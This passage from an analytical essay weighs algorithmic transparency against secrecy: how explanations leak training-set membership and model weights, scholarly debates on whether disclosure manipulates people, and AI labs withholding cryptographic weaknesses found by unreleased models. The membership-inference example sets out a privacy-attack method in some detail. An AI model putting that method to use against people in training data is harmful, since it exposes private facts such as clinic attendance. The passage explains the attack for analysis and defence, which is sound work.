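Secrecy does not fully prevent gaming either, because applicants can compare results with friends or pay an adviser to guess the rule. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues modelled this situation in 2021. A lender that publishes its rule can predict how people will respond and design the rule accordingly. If the rule is secret, people respond to their guesses, which are harder to predict. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in errors the "price of opacity" and identify conditions under which the lender would do better to publish. Secrecy is also unfair if only some applicants can afford good advice.

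### How explanations expose other people

An explanation can reveal private information even if it seems to describe only the system. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on patients from its HIV clinic to predict whether a drug will work. An employer who finds out that an employee's record was in the training data learns that the employee attended the clinic. An attempt to find out whether a record was in the training data is called a membership inference attack.

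Such attacks rely on the fact that networks are often more confident about cases they trained on. Many explanations report how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. If the network's last step converts a total $z$ into a probability $p$ with the usual S-shaped function, the influence of input $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}.$$

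Suppose $\partial z/\partial x_j$ is 2. For a patient in the training data, the network might give $p = 0.99$, so the influence is about 0.02. For a similar patient outside the training data, it might give $p = 0.7$, so the influence is 0.42. An employer who submitted the employee's details and got unusually small influences would have reason to suspect that the record was in the training data.

The employer would already need to know the details the network uses, and the attack would make mistakes because some patients are easy cases. If the hospital already displays $p$, the explanation may add little. But if it displays only "yes" or "no", the explanation reveals a confidence the hospital had hidden. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in 2021 that explanations of this kind can leak significant information about membership.

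Explanations that use past cases are riskier because they can reveal information about real people. A diagnostic system might justify its answer by showing a similar tumour from a real patient, or a lender might answer a rejected applicant by describing the most similar person it accepted. The lender could instead make up an altered application, as in the insurance example.

Explanations can also expose the model. In a linear formula, the influence of each input is its weight, so a single explanation that lists every input's influence reveals every weight. An insurer that wants to keep its formula secret would have to explain its decisions some other way.

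Turilli and Floridi count privacy among the principles that restrict who may see information, and most of these leaks come from ignoring such restrictions. A doctor treating a patient may safely see an explanation that the hospital should not put on a public website. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in CK's case, where a court or regulator could examine other people's scores before deciding what CK could see.

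### Disclosure that steers people

FICO publishes the main factors in its credit scores, which American lenders widely use, and the weight of each. Payment history counts for 35% of the score, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each. Hao Wang argued in 2022 that such disclosures, which look like helpful transparency, can be a form of manipulation.

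Wang's argument draws on Michel Foucault's account of disciplinary power, which works by getting people to hold themselves to a norm. When a company publishes what raises a credit score, it also tells people how a good borrower behaves. If it presents the score as scientific, people have less reason to question that standard. They then change their behaviour without anyone forcing them to, and the company benefits. For example, a borrower might take out an unnecessary loan to improve her mix of credit.

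Michael Klenk agreed with earlier papers in 2023 that transparency can be manipulative, but thought they had misunderstood manipulation. Those papers tied manipulation to exploiting a vulnerability, such as a tendency to regard algorithms as objective. On Klenk's "indifference view", someone manipulates others by trying to influence them without caring whether the method helps them see good reasons for what they do.

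On Klenk's view, someone can manipulate people with the truth. An insurer might have two true explanations for a refusal, one about the driver's claims and one about mileage. If it gives whichever produces fewer complaints, and does not care whether drivers learn anything useful from it, it manipulates them even though both explanations are faithful. An insurer that chose the same explanation because it was the most useful would not be manipulating anyone. This distinction would be hard for a regulator to apply, since the two insurers' letters could be identical, but the regulator could ask for the tests an insurer used to choose the wording.

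Ulrik Franke replied to Wang that even if a published score sets norms, it does not follow that this is bad. Someone who thinks people should pay their debts on time may welcome a score that encourages it.

Secrecy would not remove the pressure, since people who need loans would still try to raise a hidden score and would have to rely on rumours. Disclosure disciplines borrowers, but it also lets them plan, which is one of the interests Vredenburgh wants to protect. Wang's argument is strongest where people learn the rule but cannot question it. The problem in those cases is mostly the lender's power over the rule, and disclosing the reasons for the rule and letting people challenge them would help more than hiding the rule.

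### The withheld cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

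Different audiences learned different amounts:

| Audience | What it learned |
|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses, directly from the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery, from its American partner through classified channels |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Enough for its chief executive to call the matter urgent, though he could not share all the details |
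| The public | That weaknesses exist, that there is no immediate threat, and that organisations should switch to newer standards |

The case for this arrangement is strong. A published method might help attackers before organisations had time to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Organisations can also protect themselves without the method by switching to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. The public therefore has enough information to choose a replacement.

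A bank has less help in deciding how fast to switch. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the switch immediately, while the British agency kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Each timetable may be reasonable for the systems it covers, but a bank that does not know which algorithm is weak, or how weak, cannot easily tell which timetable to follow.

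The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the claims. Neither the companies nor the government had said whether the flaws merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the affected standards completely, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Without that information, speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings rattled markets that week.

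Even the reassurance that there is no immediate threat is hard to interpret. Constantin (2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that AI labs told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute. The warning is compatible with the reassurance, but it could change how an outsider plans for the next few years. Axios also likened the agency's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", which the public cannot easily hold to account.

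An earlier rumour, that an AI model had secretly broken widely used cryptography, ended differently. People had speculated for two weeks, and some falsely claimed that the model had broken RSA. Anthropic then published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of them described an attack that would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Cryptographers could read the papers and judge the danger themselves.

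Some discoveries are very easy to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone with the code for the HAWK attack can run it on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts often still have to check that the proof states the right theorem.

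Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps offer some evidence without revealing their methods. If their attack worked in practice, outsiders could create a public key and ask the companies to recover the matching private key. That would reveal which algorithm was weak, though not how to break it. This test would not work for a weakness that nobody can yet exploit, which may be what the companies have found. They could also publish a commitment to their full results, the digital sealed envelope that Kroll and colleagues describe, so people could later confirm what the companies knew in December.

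For now, the best outside evidence is the British agency's statement that the discovery is new and valid. This resembles a confidential audit, and it is stronger evidence than the companies' word alone. But the agency learned of the discovery from the US government, and when asked who had made it and why the details were secret, it referred the questions to the NSA.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she also writes that much of modern cryptography's strength comes from decades of open research and independent review, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy can only delay wider knowledge of a finding, and the case for it weakens as more organisations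 replace the vulnerable algorithms. The joint statement gives no date for publishing the details.
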